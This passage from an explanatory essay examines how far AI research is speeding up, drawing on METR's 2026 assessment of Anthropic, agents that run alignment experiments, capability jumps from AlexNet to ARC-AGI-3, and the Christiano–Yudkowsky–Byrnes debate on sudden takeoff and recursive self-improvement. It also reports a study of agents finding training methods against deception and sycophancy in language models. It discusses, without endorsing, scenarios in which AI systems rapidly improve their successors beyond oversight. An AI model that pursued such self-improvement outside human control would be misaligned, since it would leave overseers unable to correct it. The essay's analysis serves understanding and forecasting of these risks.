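The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the companies don't publish how much computation they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used one-third as much computation as training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-size experiments is the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also largely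 explains why the second model fits the data almost perfectly, since a fixed fraction of training computation must rise and fall with it.

If researchers can learn as much from a small model as from one a thousand times larger, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Small tests predict the results of large ones less reliably for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

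METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

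Even a doubling would imply that computation was a serious constraint, because researchers' labor must have sped up much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training computation. If each normally contributes half and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
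2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally (σ = 1 in the formula above), research effort is the square root of their product. With the same computation for experiments, doubling the effort takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold.

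Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12-fold, which agrees surprisingly well with the last figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and experts disagree about how a labor speedup converts into faster progress. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the labor speedup needed to double progress at about 5-fold, and took an estimate by Anthropic to imply about 40-fold.

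If METR's estimate is roughly right, the extra labor did help, which is evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero. The estimate is also compatible with a strong constraint, because a tenfold increase in labor would have only doubled progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

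Computation is likely to matter more as labor becomes cheaper. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems do all the work of improving their successors. The Decoder reports that only computation limits the pace of improvement in that scenario.

### AI agents that run experiments

AI systems can already run small experiments faster and more cheaply than people. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small network and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up 3-fold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold on average in April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup.

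Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more open-ended task. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, and asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduced them. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

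1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. Propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-center chip similar to the H100.
4. Submit the trained model to a separate program, which scores it on three to five tests.

The overall score multiplied the improvements on the separate tests and took a root, so a method that left any test unimproved scored zero. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

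For seven of the problems, Chen's group also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. People chose the problems and the tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can decide what is worth measuring.

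Each of these experiments was small even by the standards of 2017. Half an hour on an H200 provides at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the transformer paper's total. But 150 of them use up to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost seven times that total, and the agents started from models that other companies had already trained at much greater expense. Cheap labor can increase demand for computation by letting a laboratory test many more ideas.

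In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude rated how far each kind of task was automated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. The figure depends on Claude's judgment of its own role, and it measures Claude's share of tasks, which can differ from its share of the progress.

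EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computation in one week of July. The two percentages cover different periods and count different things, but they suggest that the work Claude leads uses less computation than the rest. This would be the case if agents mostly ran small experiments and people still directed most of the large ones.

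## How small results become sudden jumps in capability

An AI result can surprise people because progress sped up, or because progress continued at the same rate and they had expected less. Benchmark records show whether progress sped up, and dated forecasts show what people expected. Both are more reliable than people's memories of being surprised.

### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is an improvement much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would predict. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, expresses the size of a jump as the number of additional years that progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the new result.

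Only two ImageNet contests came before AlexNet, with winning errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. On the raw error rate, the calculation is:

earlier trend: 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year

expected in 2012: 25.8 − 2.4 = 23.4%

AlexNet: 16.4%, or 7.0 points better

size of the jump: 7.0 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3 years

The raw error rate is a questionable scale, because reducing the error from 50% to 49% is much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. The group therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error, and got jumps of 4 and 6 years, respectively. It was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so AlexNet did not qualify.

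This conclusion depends on a line through two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The best 2012 entry without a neural network had an error of 26.2%, which gives another estimate of the old trend. It suggests that the older methods had improved by only one percentage point a year since 2010, and AlexNet's jump is much larger relative to that trend.

| Scale | Trend from the 2010 and 2011 winners | Trend of the older methods, 2010 to 2012 |
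|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 10 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 4 years | 13 years |
| Reciprocal of the error | 6 years | 17 years |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably exaggerated, because the 2012 categories were harder. The true figures could be anywhere between the columns, so we can't tell from the contest whether AlexNet passed the ten-year mark.

The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015, each relative to the year before. AlexNet's win in 2012 was therefore less a one-time jump than the start of faster progress. In the year of a large improvement, the two look the same, so forecasters have to guess whether progress will return to its old rate.

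How much a result surprises people also depends on how recently they checked on progress. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, in March 2016. But on the eve of the match, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open already gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, because DeepMind had announced in January that the program had beaten the European champion.

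### Parts that mature separately

AlexNet combined parts that different groups had developed for different purposes: convolutional networks for reading digits, CUDA for scientific computing, and ImageNet for testing any image recognition method. No benchmark had tested them together, so no one could tell from the ImageNet scores of 2010 and 2011 what the combination could do.

Teams that had only some of the parts did much worse. The Tokyo and Oxford teams had the pictures but not the network, Raina's group had a large network on a graphics card but not the labeled photographs, and Google's 2012 network had labels and thousands of processor cores but no shared weights. When each part depends on the others, whoever adds the last one gets most of the visible gain, even if that part is only a modest advance.

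If this explains the surprise, smaller tests should have given some warning, and Krizhevsky's results on CIFAR-10 and DanNet's contest wins did. Someone who followed those results would have expected neural networks to do well on ImageNet, but could hardly have predicted an error rate of 16%, because the ImageNet pictures were far larger and came in a thousand categories instead of ten.

### Spending that catches up with a method

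In the reruns by Gundlach's group, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with computation. If budgets rise steadily, the lead also grows steadily, so a jump requires someone to spend far more on the method than anyone had before.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yet there was no jump in perplexity, a common measure that equals *e* raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces a reader's graph in which the GPT models mostly continue the perplexity trend of earlier language models. People were surprised by the range of tasks GPT-3 could do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

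AlphaGo is a better example of a sudden rise in spending. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be continuous, argues that so few people had invested in Go programs that a well-funded team could make many years' worth of ordinary progress at once. If he is right, such jumps should become rarer as companies spend more on AI, because they will already have made the cheap improvements.

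However, large companies can still increase the computation they devote to a single method very quickly. If a laboratory tests a new design on eight chips and then moves it to a cluster of 100,000 that it already owns, the computation behind the design rises 12,500-fold without any new purchase. If the design's advantage grew with computation as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would increase about 14-fold. Laboratories usually try intermediate sizes first, so their own staff get some warning, but outsiders do not.

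### A field that switches methods

A field can also appear to leap forward because many people adopt an existing method. The graphs in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show that only one or two ImageNet entries used deep learning in 2012, and almost all did a year later.

Suppose that 20 teams enter a contest each year, and that the old method has an error rate of 26% and the new one 16%. If one team uses the new method in the first year, the average error rate is 25.5%. If 18 teams use it in the second year, the average is 17%. The average has fallen by 8.5 points in a year, even though neither method has improved and the best score is still 16%.

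Anyone who judges a field by its typical result will see a jump later than someone who watches the best result. In the ImageNet contest, the best score also kept improving after teams switched to convolutional networks, probably because two dozen teams were now trying to improve these networks instead of one or two. This helps explain why the rate of improvement changed after AlexNet. Translation changed in a similar way after 2017, but more slowly, because companies had to rebuild working services.

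### Measures that hide gradual progress

Some jumps may come from the choice of score. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical graph, models score at about chance up to a certain size and then well above it. The abilities include reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing a few examples.

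Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such abilities might be a "mirage". Many of the tests count an answer only if it is completely right. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and mistakes in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets all ten right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it gets all ten right 60% of the time.

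The loss, which scaling laws predict, behaves the same way. If a model gives the right step a probability of p, its loss on that step is −ln(p), and its chance of getting ten such steps right is

p¹⁰ = e^(−10 × loss)

In the table, the loss halves from each model to the next.

| Loss per step | Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
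| 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 200 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that testing only a few model sizes makes the effect worse, because the gradual part of the curve may fall between two of them. When Schaeffer's group replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones, the apparent jumps disappeared.

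Du and colleagues defended emergence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They objected that a smooth score can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the task. One such score was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

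Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size and found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. They proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss. A better method or a larger budget can lower the loss, so either could push a model past the threshold.

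*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a different explanation from Lu and colleagues (2024). They attributed the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to work out what a task requires. If so, a model that gets better at using examples would improve on many tests at once. But this does not establish how suddenly in-context learning itself appears.

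Researchers still disagree about these jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, stresses how abruptly performance on some tasks improves and how hard this is to foresee. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts more weight on the smooth curves beneath the jumps. They disagree partly about which question to answer. Schaeffer's group explains well why a graph can jump without any sudden change inside the network. But someone who needs all ten steps done correctly is right to care about the all-or-nothing score, because for that person a model's usefulness does change quickly. A smoother measure gives earlier warning only if somebody has chosen it in advance and knows which value of it matters.

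### Surprises in the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

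| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
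| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Both reasons suggest that he misread how the trend was changing, not that any single result broke it. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

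The misses in the table are not independent evidence, because anyone who assumed the slower trend would have gotten most of these questions wrong. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had underestimated how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise, and he had assumed a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Even with a perfect forecast of those scores, he would not have known how high they had to be for AI to produce new mathematics.

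Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with interactive environments, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A rise from 1% to 70% is about six doublings in eight months.

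This is not yet a demonstrated jump by the definition above, because the test is too new to have an earlier trend. Designers also build such tests around tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero regardless of the models' underlying progress. If an environment requires many correct decisions in a row, the ten-step arithmetic also applies, and a modest gain in accuracy per decision could account for much of the rise.

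Both setups used the same model, so the 30-point difference between them came from another cause, fitting the model to a better surrounding program. Like AlexNet's parts, a model and its surrounding program can improve separately but show their full value only when combined. Higher spending may also have contributed, but testing that would require scores for the same training method at several budgets. A change of methods across the field is the least likely explanation, because it would not by itself raise the best score.

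### Whether a jump could start in a small project

These cases bear on an old argument about whether a little-known group could build an AI system far ahead of all others. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will normally build the worse version first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to be changing the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. To make this testable, he predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. World output now takes about 25 years to double. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a sudden transition about a one-in-three chance.

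Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk since the early 2000s, replied that a smooth curve is little comfort if nobody knows where on it the important changes happen. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year. Going from an IQ of 5 to 15 earns it a paper in a minor journal, while the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky also believes that the underlying progress can be sudden. He cites the first working airplane, the atomic bomb, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, and his main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second change led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so easy improvements could go unused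 for millions of years. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they will not overlook a simple change that makes a product ten times better.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky tentatively added the transformer to his list of decisive inventions. The evidence only partly supports this. Facebook's convolutional translator, published a month before the transformer, scored almost as well on the same benchmark. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-1, pre-training mattered more than the transformer. The transformer's advantage became large only later, as budgets grew.

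Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same disagreement about AI that improves AI. Christiano expects systems that are mediocre at this to come before systems that are great at it, with each generation speeding up the next. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average but grows without limit if it causes 1.001. A tiny improvement can therefore lead to a very different outcome. Astral Codex Ten argues that the comparison is weak, because programming assistants already contribute a little to research without doing all of it. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in 2026 fits Christiano's intermediate stage, but Yudkowsky could accept that stage and still expect it to be very short.

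Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the most detailed case for an obscure origin of superintelligence in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't expect language models to get there. He thinks they lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain has, and that researchers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He argues that the brain proves such a method exists, and that the method can't be very complicated because its design has to fit in the genome.

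His estimates are extreme by the standards of current AI:

- **Computation:** one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system at human level.
- **Labor:** getting from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years.
- **Time:** this might take at most two years, possibly only a single training run.

Byrnes uses the history of the transformer to defend the first estimate. Transformers and LSTMs have different scaling curves, so he sees no reason to expect a new kind of AI to follow today's curves. He also argues that nobody would notice it, because a new method attracts little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. He thinks most of the work would be finished by then.

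The founding experiments support part of this. A few people with ordinary hardware found methods that most experts had dismissed, and support vector machines once overshadowed neural networks much as language models now overshadow their rivals. But none of these methods went from irrelevant to dominant in one step. AlexNet got more than a third of its first guesses wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* counts it as the first entry to beat a beginner, and winning entries took three more years to beat the better of two trained people. Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. The equations of backpropagation fit on a page, but researchers took 26 years after it was popularized to win ImageNet with it.

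Byrnes could reply that those methods were held back by a lack of computing power and data, while his would need little of either. This is the weakest point in his argument, because the estimate that one graphics card would be enough rests on his own theory of how the brain computes, and nobody has built a working version. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as ideas that people could have had much earlier.

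He also compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The 167-year wait still supports his point that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time. But he had also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, and the proof is strong evidence against that. If these models can find ideas this difficult, the companies that run the most copies of them have a better chance than before of finding a new method first, even one that would fit on a single graphics card.
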